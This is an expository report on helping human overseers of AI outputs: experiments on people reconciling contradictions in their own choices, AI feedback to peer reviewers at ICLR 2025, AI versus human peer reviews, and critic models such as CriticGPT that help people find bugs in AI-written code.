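A tool that has found an accurate record of two conflicting judgments could use neutral reconciliation, in which the person sees both judgments and can change either, both or neither, and nobody recommends an answer. Economists have tried versions of this without AI since the 1960s, to find out whether people who break the textbook rules of rational choice think they have made a mistake. Their subjects chose between lotteries rather than chatbot answers, but the more recent experiments had no adviser, so they come close to showing what exposing a contradiction does by itself.

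### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, put 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, through three stages.

1. Each subject looked at 18 rules, drawn with colored circles that could stand for any lottery paying between $0 and $30. For each rule, the subject decided whether to let it make a later choice or to make that choice personally. Six were standard rules of decision theory, six reversed those rules, and six were arbitrary fillers.
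2. The subject then answered 33 questions by picking one of two or three lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck adapted these from earlier experiments in which people had often broken the standard rules.
3. Finally, the computer displayed the conflicts between the rules the subject had accepted and the lotteries the subject had picked. The subject could give up the rule, change the choices, do both, or leave everything alone.

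At the end, a dice roll selected one decision from the whole session to pay out, so a careless answer at any stage could cost money.

Suppose a subject has accepted transitivity, the rule that someone who chooses black over gray and gray over white should choose black over white. In the second stage, the subject chooses six times between a sure payment and the same lottery, which has a 75% chance of $25 and a 25% chance of $5. The sure amount differs each time, and the choices are scattered among other questions. The subject picks the lottery over a sure $15, but elsewhere takes a sure $14.50 over the lottery. Anyone would rather have $15 than $14.50, so the preferences form a cycle: the lottery over $15, $15 over $14.50, and $14.50 over the lottery.

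In the third stage, the subject sees the rule and the choices together, with the earlier selections in red and a short explanation of what the rule would have picked instead. Clicking on the rule unselects it, and clicking on a lottery changes the choice. The instructions told subjects they were "under no obligation to make your choices agree with the rules". Nielsen and Rehbeck report in their appendix that 32 of the 41 transitivity conflicts came from a series of sure payments. Subjects changed their choices to satisfy transitivity in 22 of the 32, made some other change in five, and changed nothing in five, and nobody kept the choices and gave up transitivity.

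### How people resolved the conflicts

Subjects wanted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the reversed rules about 10% of the time. Wanting a rule did not help them follow it. Subjects who had accepted a rule broke it at 30% of opportunities, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking labelers which principles they hold may therefore reveal very little about whether they apply them.

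In the 468 conflicts with standard rules, subjects changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time and gave up the rule 13% of the time. They left 37% of the conflicts standing. The results varied a great deal from rule to rule. (The rows for standard rules omit a few cases in which the subject made some other change.)

| Rule | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit the reversed rule |
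|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Give the same answer when the same question comes back | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both should not change your choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
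| Independence | If you pick A over B, mixing each with the same third lottery should not change your choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance | Pick the lottery with the better chance of reaching any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |
| All six | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% of 124 |

Most of these conflicts have no correct resolution. For example, Nielsen and Rehbeck deliberately picked pairs of lotteries that people find about equally good. Within a session of about an hour, subjects who had accepted the consistency rule still answered the same question differently about 28% of the time. The subjects repaired most of these conflicts, but we can't tell whether they settled on the better lottery.

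Dominance is different because one lottery is better for anyone who wants more money. In one question, the first lottery paid $16 with a probability of 80%, $4 with 19% and $0.50 with 1%. The second paid $16 with 61%, $13 with 18% and $0.50 with 21%. The first gives a better chance of getting at least $4, at least $13 and at least $16, but the second may look attractive because two of its three prizes are large. Subjects accepted dominance more often than any other rule (90%), and 85% of those who accepted it then broke it.

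So dominance provides an independent standard for roughly testing whether neutral reconciliation improves judgment. In 56 of the 194 conflicts, subjects switched to the better lottery. In 41 they gave up a sound rule, and in 95 they kept both the rule and their original choice. They therefore kept the worse lottery at least 70% of the time, even after seeing the conflict and an explanation. It is hard to know how many understood the conflict. The rule appeared as a picture of mixed colored circles, and subjects could easily miss its connection to a choice between $13 and $16. An overseer's tool would probably work better if it explained a conflict in the terms of the case instead of displaying the general principle beside it.

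Some subjects may also have been tired. Subjects saw six conflicts each on average, and one saw 22. They left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at their last. That difference could be due to chance, but in another version of the experiment, where subjects paid $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule, the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. A labeler who gets a list of 40 contradictions at the end of a shift may leave most of them unresolved for the same reason.

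### Which results survived a second look

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reran the original analysis and got the same numbers, but they objected to the way Nielsen and Rehbeck had pooled them. A subject with ten conflicts counted ten times as much as a subject with one, and dominance, with four questions, counted for more than branch independence, with one. Bayle and colleagues instead gave each subject a single score for every accepted rule that the subject had broken:

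$$\text{reconciliation rate} = \frac{\theta_{\text{before}} - \theta_{\text{after}}}{\theta_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of a rule's questions on which the subject's choices break the rule. If someone breaks a rule on three of four questions and then repairs two of those choices, their rate is two thirds. Giving up the rule doesn't raise the rate, because it leaves the choices unchanged.

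By this measure, subjects still repaired more violations of the standard rules than of the reversed ones overall. But when Bayle and colleagues compared each rule with its own reversal, they found a clear difference only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They conclude that people regard violations as mistakes only for these two rules. That conclusion seems fair for independence and dominance, where subjects had many conflicts and changed their choices in about a third of them. It is too strong for consistency, where subjects repaired 79% of conflicts. The comparison probably showed no clear difference there because so few people had accepted the reversed rule that it produced only seven conflicts. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for a larger sample.

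They suggest that complexity explains the pattern. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involved mixtures of lotteries, and people may not recognize when they violate a rule they only half understand. If so, showing overseers their contradictions will work best when the conflict is simple, such as two different labels on the same pair of answers. It may do little to help someone who has applied a complicated safety policy unevenly across twenty cases.

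Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. The main result held but was much weaker. The average reconciliation rate was 21% for the standard rule and 7% for its reversal, compared with 71% and 17% in the original laboratory data. Of the online participants, 78% accepted the standard rule and 51% accepted the reversed one. These figures add up to 129%, so at least 29% of participants must have accepted both, although the two rules make opposite choices.

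The online participants came from Prolific, where Wu recruited the labelers who often missed swapped answers, so they are probably a better guide to paid labelers than undergraduates in a laboratory. Many of them may have clicked through without much thought. If so, a tool that treats every "yes, I accept that principle" as a considered commitment would find contradictions between answers that don't reflect real judgments.

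### A mistake or a considered rejection

When someone sees a conflict and changes nothing, they may not have understood it, or they may think that their choices are fine and the rule is wrong. The rule of independence has divided economists on this point for decades. In one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's questions, subjects chose between a sure $10 and an 80% chance of $13.50. In another, they chose between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. The second pair is just the first pair with a 75% chance of getting nothing added to both sides:

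$$0.25 \times 100\% = 25\% \qquad\qquad 0.25 \times 80\% = 20\%$$

Independence therefore requires the same choice in both pairs. Many people take the sure $10 in the first pair and the gamble with the larger prize in the second. The economist Maurice Allais thought such patterns reasonable, since certainty is worth something and the second pair offers none. Leonard Savage, who built his theory of rational choice on a closely related rule, had made similar choices himself, but after thinking about it he reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Of the 37 subjects who accepted independence and then violated it on these questions, 11 changed their choices to follow the rule, four gave up the rule, and 21 left the conflict unresolved.

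In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 subjects to make hypothetical choices that test Savage's sure-thing principle, which says to ignore any event in which both options would give the same result. The subjects then read an argument for following the principle and one for breaking it, and few of them changed their choices. In a 2024 paper, Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse repeated the experiment with real money and a much larger sample. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024), the participants in this repeat broke the principle systematically only after reading the arguments.

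Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball got a different result in 2020 without stating any rule. They asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same decision in more than one form. When a student's answers differed, the researchers pointed out the inconsistency and let the student reconsider. On average, the students moved toward the answers that independence requires. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results differed. But a labeling tool could use a method close to that of Benjamin and colleagues, because the tool would only have to show that two questions amount to the same one.

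A violation can also have a good reason behind it. In their own experiment, Herweg and colleagues (2026) used lotteries whose payoffs all depend on the same random draw. Three of them looked like this:

| Lottery | First result (40%) | Second result (30%) | Third result (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Middle | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Safe | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates finding out that the other option would have paid much more can make choices that form a cycle. They choose the middle lottery over the risky one to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14. They choose the safe lottery over the middle one to avoid getting €3 when they could have had €9, and the risky lottery over the safe one to avoid getting €9 when they could have had €24. The choices of the person in the $14.50 example above also form a cycle, but here the same concern explains all three choices.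 A tool that looked only for cycles would flag both people in the same way.

Herweg and colleagues tested four rules on 237 people at the University of Bonn. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and making choices that fit it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the 948 pairs of a person and a rule, 240 were clearly one or the other. About 70% of the 240 were intentional, which seems to contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck directly.

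Much of the disagreement comes from whom each study counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck examined conflicts only among subjects who had first accepted the rule, while Herweg and colleagues included everyone. Herweg and colleagues' figures on how many people changed their minds about a rule imply that 118 of the 167 intentional violations came from people who had never accepted it, and who therefore weren't contradicting themselves. Without those violations, and two mistakes excluded for the same reason, 120 cases remain, of which 71 (59%) were mistakes and 49 (41%) were rejections of the rule. When Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects made their judgments consistent, they changed their choices 79% of the time and gave up the rule the other 21%. Rejection was therefore still more common in Herweg and colleagues' experiment than in Nielsen and Rehbeck's, but it no longer accounts for a majority of cases.

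For an overseer's tool, the practical consequence is that it should confirm that a person accepts a principle before reporting that they have broken it. It should also make giving up the principle as easy as changing the verdict. Even then, leaving a conflict standing can be reasonable. Nielsen and Rehbeck note a view among decision theorists that a person can value a rule in general and make an exception in one case, without having to abandon either. A labeler who thinks that answers should be brief, but approves a long one about drug interactions, may simply not have worked out yet where the exception ends. (Philosophers who seek reflective equilibrium treat this kind of adjustment as a normal part of moral thinking.)

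The layout of a question can matter as much as asking people to reconcile their answers later. In the Bonn experiment, 52% of subjects chose a dominated (worse) lottery at least once when the display linked the two lotteries' payoffs to the same draw. When Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the same lotteries as plain lists, with prizes in increasing order, nobody did. But Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had seen that plain format too and often chose the dominated lottery, probably because comparing those lotteries line by line makes the worse one look better. Before asking labelers to reconsider their contradictions, developers could check whether the display was causing them.

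### Revising to please the experimenter

Someone who changes a choice after seeing a conflict may only be doing what they think the experimenter wants. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the reversed rules largely to measure this. The screens for standard and reversed rules used the same language, so subjects who only wanted to please the experimenter should have treated both alike. But when laboratory subjects made their judgments consistent, they changed their choices in 79% of cases involving standard rules and only 36% of those involving reversed ones. The pattern was similar among subjects who had accepted both a rule and its reversal, so differences between the people who accepted each kind of rule don't fully explain it.

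Even so, 36% is a lot for rules this strange. Under one of them, in effect, people who prefer A to B should choose B. The difference disappeared when Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts and to fit its reversal in 31%, so the merits of the rule had no visible effect in that experiment.

The reversed rules also can't identify people who want to look rational. Such a person would accept transitivity and refuse its reversal, because it is obvious which one a professor would approve of. Benjamin and colleagues similarly objected that a sensible-looking rule is itself an argument for following it, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects saw no argument against it. Herweg and colleagues add that the absurd rules may have made the standard ones look better by comparison. When they left out the absurd rules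 and gave the others the neutral name "choice assistants", only 61% of their subjects' decisions favored a rule, ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. In the Ohio experiment, 82% had accepted branch independence. The subjects and the pictures also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the absurd rules.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants also took a test made of questions with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36% of conflicts and gave up the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average split about evenly, at 27% and 30%. Participants who changed their choices first clicked after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who gave up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that quick revisers may have had a stronger preference for the rule, but deference or using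 the rule to settle a close call would produce much the same pattern. One participant reported finding the inconsistent choices the hardest to make and changing them all to match the rule.

There is also evidence that people sincerely wanted to revise. In the laboratory, where sessions paid about $14 on average, 46% of subjects were willing to give up a $1 bonus for the chance to have revised choices count toward their pay. Slovic and Tversky's subjects mostly kept their original choices, which also suggests that people don't automatically give way when an experimenter explains their violation. The desire to please probably accounts for only some of the revisions, and for more of them among inattentive people online.

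An AI assistant can pressure people to revise their judgments even if it never states an opinion. An alert that reads "these judgments are inconsistent" implies that something needs fixing, and whichever judgment is presented as the principle may look like the one to keep. Herweg and colleagues tried to reduce this pressure by letting subjects review all their choices, including those that broke no rule, and by telling them only what the choice assistant would have picked. A labeling tool could do the same by mixing pairs of consistent judgments into the review. If labelers changed those nearly as often as the conflicting ones, most of the revisions would have little to do with the contradiction.

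### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

Neutral reconciliation relies on people finding fault with themselves, which they are often bad at. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) reports nine experiments that tested a way around this. Participants made decisions using relevant information, such as user reviews, along with details that shouldn't matter, such as a person's race, age or gender. They then judged how far bias had affected a set of decisions. Some saw the decisions as their own, and others saw them as those of an algorithm trained on their decisions.

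Participants saw more bias in decisions they believed came from the algorithm, even when the decisions were identical. In some of the experiments, the researchers showed people their own ratings and told them that an algorithm had produced them. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, by Morewedge, adds that the effect held when participants could earn a cash bonus for matching another person's assessment of bias in the same decisions. It also held among members of the group facing the bias.

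Since the decisions were the same, the two assessments of bias couldn't both be right. People might have been too easy on themselves or too hard on the algorithm. Two comparisons suggest they were too easy on themselves. Participants saw as much bias in the algorithm trained on their decisions as in other people's decisions, so a general suspicion of algorithms is unlikely to be the cause. They were also more likely to see the influence of race when the decisions were attributed to an algorithm, but not the influence of user reviews, which they had no reason to be embarrassed about. The effect was strongest among people most prone to the "bias blind spot", the tendency to think oneself less biased than others. People may still overestimate bias in everyone except themselves, and the cash bonus wouldn't rule that out, because it rewarded agreement with another participant, not accuracy.

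Participants were also more likely to correct decisions that they attributed to the algorithm. *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?* (Callahan, 2024) reports that these corrections reduced the actual bias in the ratings. This is better evidence of improvement than most of the lottery experiments offer, because researchers can check whether race still predicts a rating without relying on the judgment of the participant or the algorithm. It doesn't quite show that the ratings became more accurate, since a person can remove the influence of race from a rating and still judge the reviews badly.

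### A model of the overseer as a mirror

The result suggests that a tool could train a model on an overseer's past judgments and ask the overseer to criticize the model. ARTICLE, the method that predicts a person's labels from ten examples, already does the first part. Suppose a labeler tends to mark down answers with clumsy grammar even when they are correct. The labeler may defend each decision separately when shown their own record, but may spot the problem at once in a model that keeps rejecting correct but clumsy answers. The tool can then show which of their own labels the model learned this from.

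Such a tool couldn't honestly copy the experiments in which people saw their own ratings under a false name, because it would give the labeler a false record, as the choice-blindness experiments did. An honest tool would need a real model, which would make mistakes that the labeler never made. The labeler could then dismiss a real bias as the model's error, or accept blame for an error that only the model made. Showing the labeler their original labels after they have criticized the model would help with both problems.

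Biases about race and gender are also easier to agree on than most contradictions in labeling. Participants presumably already knew that race shouldn't affect the rating, so seeing its influence was enough to show them what to change. A labeler who learns that they favor brevity in medical answers and detail in legal ones still has to decide whether that is a bias or a sensible distinction. Correcting a model's decisions also may not change how the labeler judges later answers. In *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (Advanced Science News), Morewedge said the work was at an early stage and described seeing one's biases as only the first step in reducing them.

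A model of the overseer could even make their judgment worse. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who interacted with a biased algorithm became more biased themselves. This shift was as large as the gain in accuracy among people who interacted with an accurate algorithm, yet participants thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one. A labeler who reviews a model's imitation of their habits might notice those habits, or might start to find them normal. Asking the labeler to look for faults probably makes them more likely to notice. Researchers could test this by having some labelers review a model trained on their labels, others review their own labels, and a third group label again, and then comparing all three groups on new items with known answers.

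## AI feedback on peer reviewers' own reports at ICLR 2025

Unlike labelers who only click on the better answer, peer reviewers have to write down their reasons, which an assistant can then examine. These experts advise journals and conferences on which papers to accept. Their task is similar to expert review of AI outputs, since they read something long and technical, list its faults and score it. In late 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, tried giving reviewers AI comments on their reports. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, describes the trial. The system read both the paper and the report and looked for flaws in the report, whereas critics of AI outputs look for flaws in the work under review.

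### How the agent wrote and checked its comments

The Review Feedback Agent targeted vague remarks such as "not novel", questions that the paper had already answered, and unprofessional language. It called Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from mid-2024, five times, with different instructions each time.

1. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a report, two "actors" read it alongside the paper. Each independently listed the remarks that needed work and drafted a suggestion for each.
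2. An aggregator merged the two lists and kept the better version of any duplicate.
3. A critic checked that every quotation from the paper appeared there word for word. It corrected or deleted mistaken suggestions and removed petty ones.
4. A formatter paired each of the reviewer's remarks with the comment on it.
5. Four automated tests then blocked the feedback if it only praised the reviewer, addressed the paper's authors by mistake, repeated the reviewer's point without adding anything, or had the wrong format. After a failure, the whole process ran once more, and after a second failure the reviewer received nothing.

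None of the four tests checked whether the feedback was true. That check was left to the critic, which was the same model as the actors and may have made the same mistakes.

One reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?", referring to a family of language models. The agent pointed out that a table in the paper seemed to give results for Llama 2-7B, and asked whether this answered the question. The reviewer changed the question to "How is the performance on Llama3 with the alpaca dataset?", correcting the mistake but still requesting more results.

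Corrections like this were rare because the actors could question a reviewer's reading of the paper only if they were certain of the error. In nearly half of its 69,836 comments, the agent asked reviewers to clarify their concerns about a paper's methods.

Such requests can bring out unstated premises. Another reviewer objected that three theorems needed "interpolation", and called this a strong assumption. When the agent asked why the assumption was a problem in this paper, the reviewer cited earlier work that had gone beyond it, which the authors could check and answer. But, as with Wu's labelers, the reason a reviewer gives when asked may not be what prompted the objection.

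### What reviewers did with the feedback

Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews were selected for feedback. This gave 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 controls. The agent found nothing to improve in 2,692 of the selected reviews and failed its own tests on another 829, so 18,946 reviews received comments. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the comments. Reviewers could ignore them, and the agent never edited a review.

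Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reports that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly favors the agent because it leaves out the selected reports that were already good. But even counting all 22,467 selected reports, the revision rate is at least 22.4%, more than twice that of the control group, so the feedback clearly caused many reviewers to revise.

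Reviewers who revised their reports adopted an estimated 12,222 suggestions, which is two thirds of the suggestions they received and about 18% of all the suggestions the agent made. A language model counted the adopted suggestions, and it agreed with human labels in 92% of 222 test cases.

Some reviewers followed the agent's advice and also copied its wording. One had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The agent suggested asking about other visual tasks and offered two sample questions, which the reviewer pasted into the report unchanged. Thakkar and colleagues had designed the agent to refine existing points without adding new ones, but the paper's authors now had to answer two questions written by an AI. The reviewer may well have wanted to ask them anyway.

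Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reports without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar present this as evidence that the feedback improved reviews in 89% of cases. But the sample included only reports whose reviewers had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Most reviewers who received feedback changed nothing. The researchers also didn't rate revisions from the control group, where reviewers may have improved their reports by rereading them without AI comments.

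Length may explain part of the preference. Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that had been lengthened without adding useful information. The words added at ICLR often did contain useful information, as in the interpolation example, but a general preference between two versions can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of length.

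### Scores and acceptance decisions

After the review period, authors wrote rebuttals and reviewers could reply and change their scores. Because the assignment was random, we can compare the two groups directly.

| Outcome | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to the report before authors saw it | 7 | 21 |
| Reviewers who changed a score before authors saw it | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Length of authors' rebuttals, in words | 807 | 855 |
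| Length of reviewers' replies, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the rebuttal period | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Slightly more reviewers changed their scores after feedback, but the average change didn't differ significantly between the groups in either period. Acceptance rates didn't differ significantly either. (The last row compares papers with no selected reviews to papers with at least one.) With roughly 3,900 and 7,700 papers in the two groups, the results are compatible with anything from a tiny fall in the acceptance rate to a rise of about three percentage points, so a large effect on decisions is very unlikely but a small one is possible.

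In a randomized experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kim and colleagues found that AI assistance affected the text of reviews more than the verdicts, as in the ICLR trial. For some papers, the conference banned reviewers from using language models. For others, it let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish their writing, but not to judge it. Reviews under the second policy were about 7% longer, but average scores were nearly the same (3.32 out of 6, compared with 3.31 under the ban), as were acceptance rates (26.5% and 27.0%). Many reviewers broke the rules, and 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban admitted using a language model, so the experiment probably understates the effect of AI assistance.

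Some verdicts may have improved even though the average score didn't change. If feedback led ten reviewers to raise scores that were too low and ten others to lower scores that were too high, the average could stay the same while all 20 scores got better. The ICLR trial measured length and engagement directly, and informativeness through the two researchers' preferences, but it couldn't detect better scores because nobody knew what the right scores were.

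Researchers could measure this by planting known errors in papers. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at another machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. A trial could test whether feedback raises that rate. The ICLR data could also show whether reviewers of the same paper agreed more when all of them had received feedback. Agreement has room to improve. Thakkar and colleagues note that two NeurIPS committees in 2014 reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers they both reviewed.

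The agent also couldn't check whether a reviewer's score matched the stated reasons, because Thakkar and colleagues withheld the scores and told it to ignore any remark that mentioned a rating. If a reviewer called a paper excellent, listed two small faults and gave it 3 out of 10, the agent could have requested more detail about the faults but would have missed the contradiction. They also told it to skip comments about a paper's strengths, so its feedback could address vague criticism but not vague praise. This could have made reviews harsher, if reviewers strengthened their objections, or kinder, if they dropped the ones they couldn't support.

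### Reviewers who chose to revise

Among reviewers who received feedback, those who revised their reviews were more likely than the others to lower a paper's soundness score and to raise their own confidence score before the authors saw the review. They also raised their scores for the paper by more during the rebuttal period. The feedback may have made these reviewers stricter and more certain at first, and more open to the authors' replies later, but these differences don't establish this.

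But the reviewers chose whether to revise. Those who had submitted early revised more often, and Thakkar and colleagues suggest that they were better organized and more engaged. A conscientious reviewer is more likely to reread a report, reconsider the score and take a rebuttal seriously, with or without an AI. The same problem affects the 80 added words, since being selected for feedback added only 14 words to the average report. Comparing the randomized groups avoids this problem, and their average score changes were about the same.

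Even if the feedback made some reviewers more confident, that wouldn't show they had become more accurate. Writing out a fuller case for an opinion may make a person surer of it whether or not it is right.

### AI reviews that editors preferred to experts' reviews

The agent used a 2024 model to improve what people had written. Helping the human reviewer may seem pointless if a newer model can write a better review by itself. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tested whether one can, using 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before journal submission. The experts had written 134 reviews, which authors and former journal editors rated very highly. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with the experts' own instructions and once with a custom prompt and web search.

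GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews in pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if the model preferred it both times. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI review won every overall comparison. King and Worthington also found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Three former editors each judged ten pairs without knowing that an AI had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

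Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI models think alike, so an AI judge may favor AI reviews. King and Worthington anticipated part of this objection. They had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and separately compared reviews of similar length, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. But rewriting changes only the style, so if the judge and the AI reviewer share an opinion about which faults matter, the judge will still prefer the review that raises those faults. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of shared opinions in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, where AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores.

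This can't explain the editors' preferences, but Li also objects that the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as the reviewers had. An editor can easily see that a criticism is detailed and well organized, but may have to work through the paper's methods to know whether it is true. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. GPT-5.5 also made its main comparisons without the papers. When King and Worthington later supplied them, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. That result answers only the objection about not reading the papers, and only for the AI judge.

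Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in the scientists' own subfields. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine, so the AI's list may have been more selective. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, which is the reverse of King and Worthington's result, although the models were older. Even so, the AI's advantage is hard to explain as one model overrating another's prose, because scientists did the rating.

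### Why the human verdict still needs help

In a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, each of 22,977 papers received a complete, clearly labeled AI review, with no score or recommendation, alongside its human reviews (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and exaggerated minor problems.

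Of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper and 55.6% said it hadn't. Those who said it hadn't may have had good reasons to discount it, or they may have been influenced without noticing, like the people in Teng and colleagues' chatbot experiment. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no control group to show whether the reviews changed or improved decisions.

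As a way to find faults, improving a human reviewer's report is harder to justify than it was in 2024. A conference that wants a list of errors would probably do better to ask a current model and have an expert check the list. But someone still has to decide how much each fault matters. King and Worthington's experts were helping authors improve their drafts, not deciding what to publish, and Turner argues that an accountable person should make that decision. Similarly, a doctor reviewing a medical chatbot could have a complete list of its mistakes and still have to judge whether it is safe enough to release.

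Leaving the verdict to AI also has risks. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans, so all the reviewers on an AI panel could easily miss the same flaw. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. An overseer who simply accepts an AI's assessment is over-relying on it and could be misled by the same kind of rewriting.

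An assistant could help reviewers check their scores, which the ICLR agent ignored. Suppose a reviewer gives one paper a low score for testing its method on a single dataset, but gives a high score to another paper with the same limitation. The assistant could show the reviewer both reports and ask why the scores differ. The reviewer might explain that the second paper was mainly a mathematical proof, or might realize that one of the scores was unfair.

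## Critic models that help people check AI-written code

Before the ICLR trial, OpenAI had tested critic models that help labelers judge AI outputs, on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024. Code suits these tests because an experimenter can put a known bug into a program and see who finds it.

### The first critics, for summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. Labelers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques to read. They found about 50% more flaws with the model's help and edited only 15% of the model critiques they used.

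To get an independent standard, the researchers had labelers write some misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-notice flaw, and describe the flaw. Other labelers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The writers of these summaries also judged the critiques, and accepted 73% of those from unassisted labelers and 71% of those from assisted ones. Assisted labelers made more critiques, so at these rates they also made more mistaken ones, roughly 0.4 per summary compared with 0.2 for unassisted labelers.

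Labelers also gave model-written summaries lower ratings when they had critiques to help them, with the average falling from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Many of the unassisted ratings were probably too generous, but nobody checked these critiques against a known flaw, so part of the drop could have come from critiques steering labelers toward lower ratings.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved on to Python code and trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF. They built it from a GPT-4 model, mostly using answers from ChatGPT's training data.

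1. A labeler edited an answer to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in review. The labeler also ran an existing critic on the altered code, and was supposed to submit only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same labeler compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the labeler's own description. They rated each on whether it mentioned the bug, missed any severe problem, invented a problem or made a trivial complaint, and also gave it an overall rating.
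3. The researchers fitted a reward model to the overall ratings and used it to train the critic.
4. When the critic reviewed new code, a search generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest total:

$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticized}$$

A larger $\lambda$ favors longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but raise more false alarms. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward score of 3.0, and another has five comments and a reward score of 2.4. The shorter critique has the higher total when $\lambda = 0.1$ (3.2 to 2.9), but the longer one does when $\lambda = 0.3$ (3.9 to 3.6). McAleese and colleagues said they did not know which balance would produce the best training labels.

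Labelers disagreed more when comparing critiques of unaltered code than critiques of code with inserted bugs, and critics trained only on the unaltered-code comparisons performed much worse.

### What people added to the model

The human reviewers came from the pool of labelers who rated ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. Assisted reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. McAleese and colleagues used both inserted bugs and natural ones that an earlier labeler had caught. They charted most of the results without printing percentages, so only the order of those results is clear.

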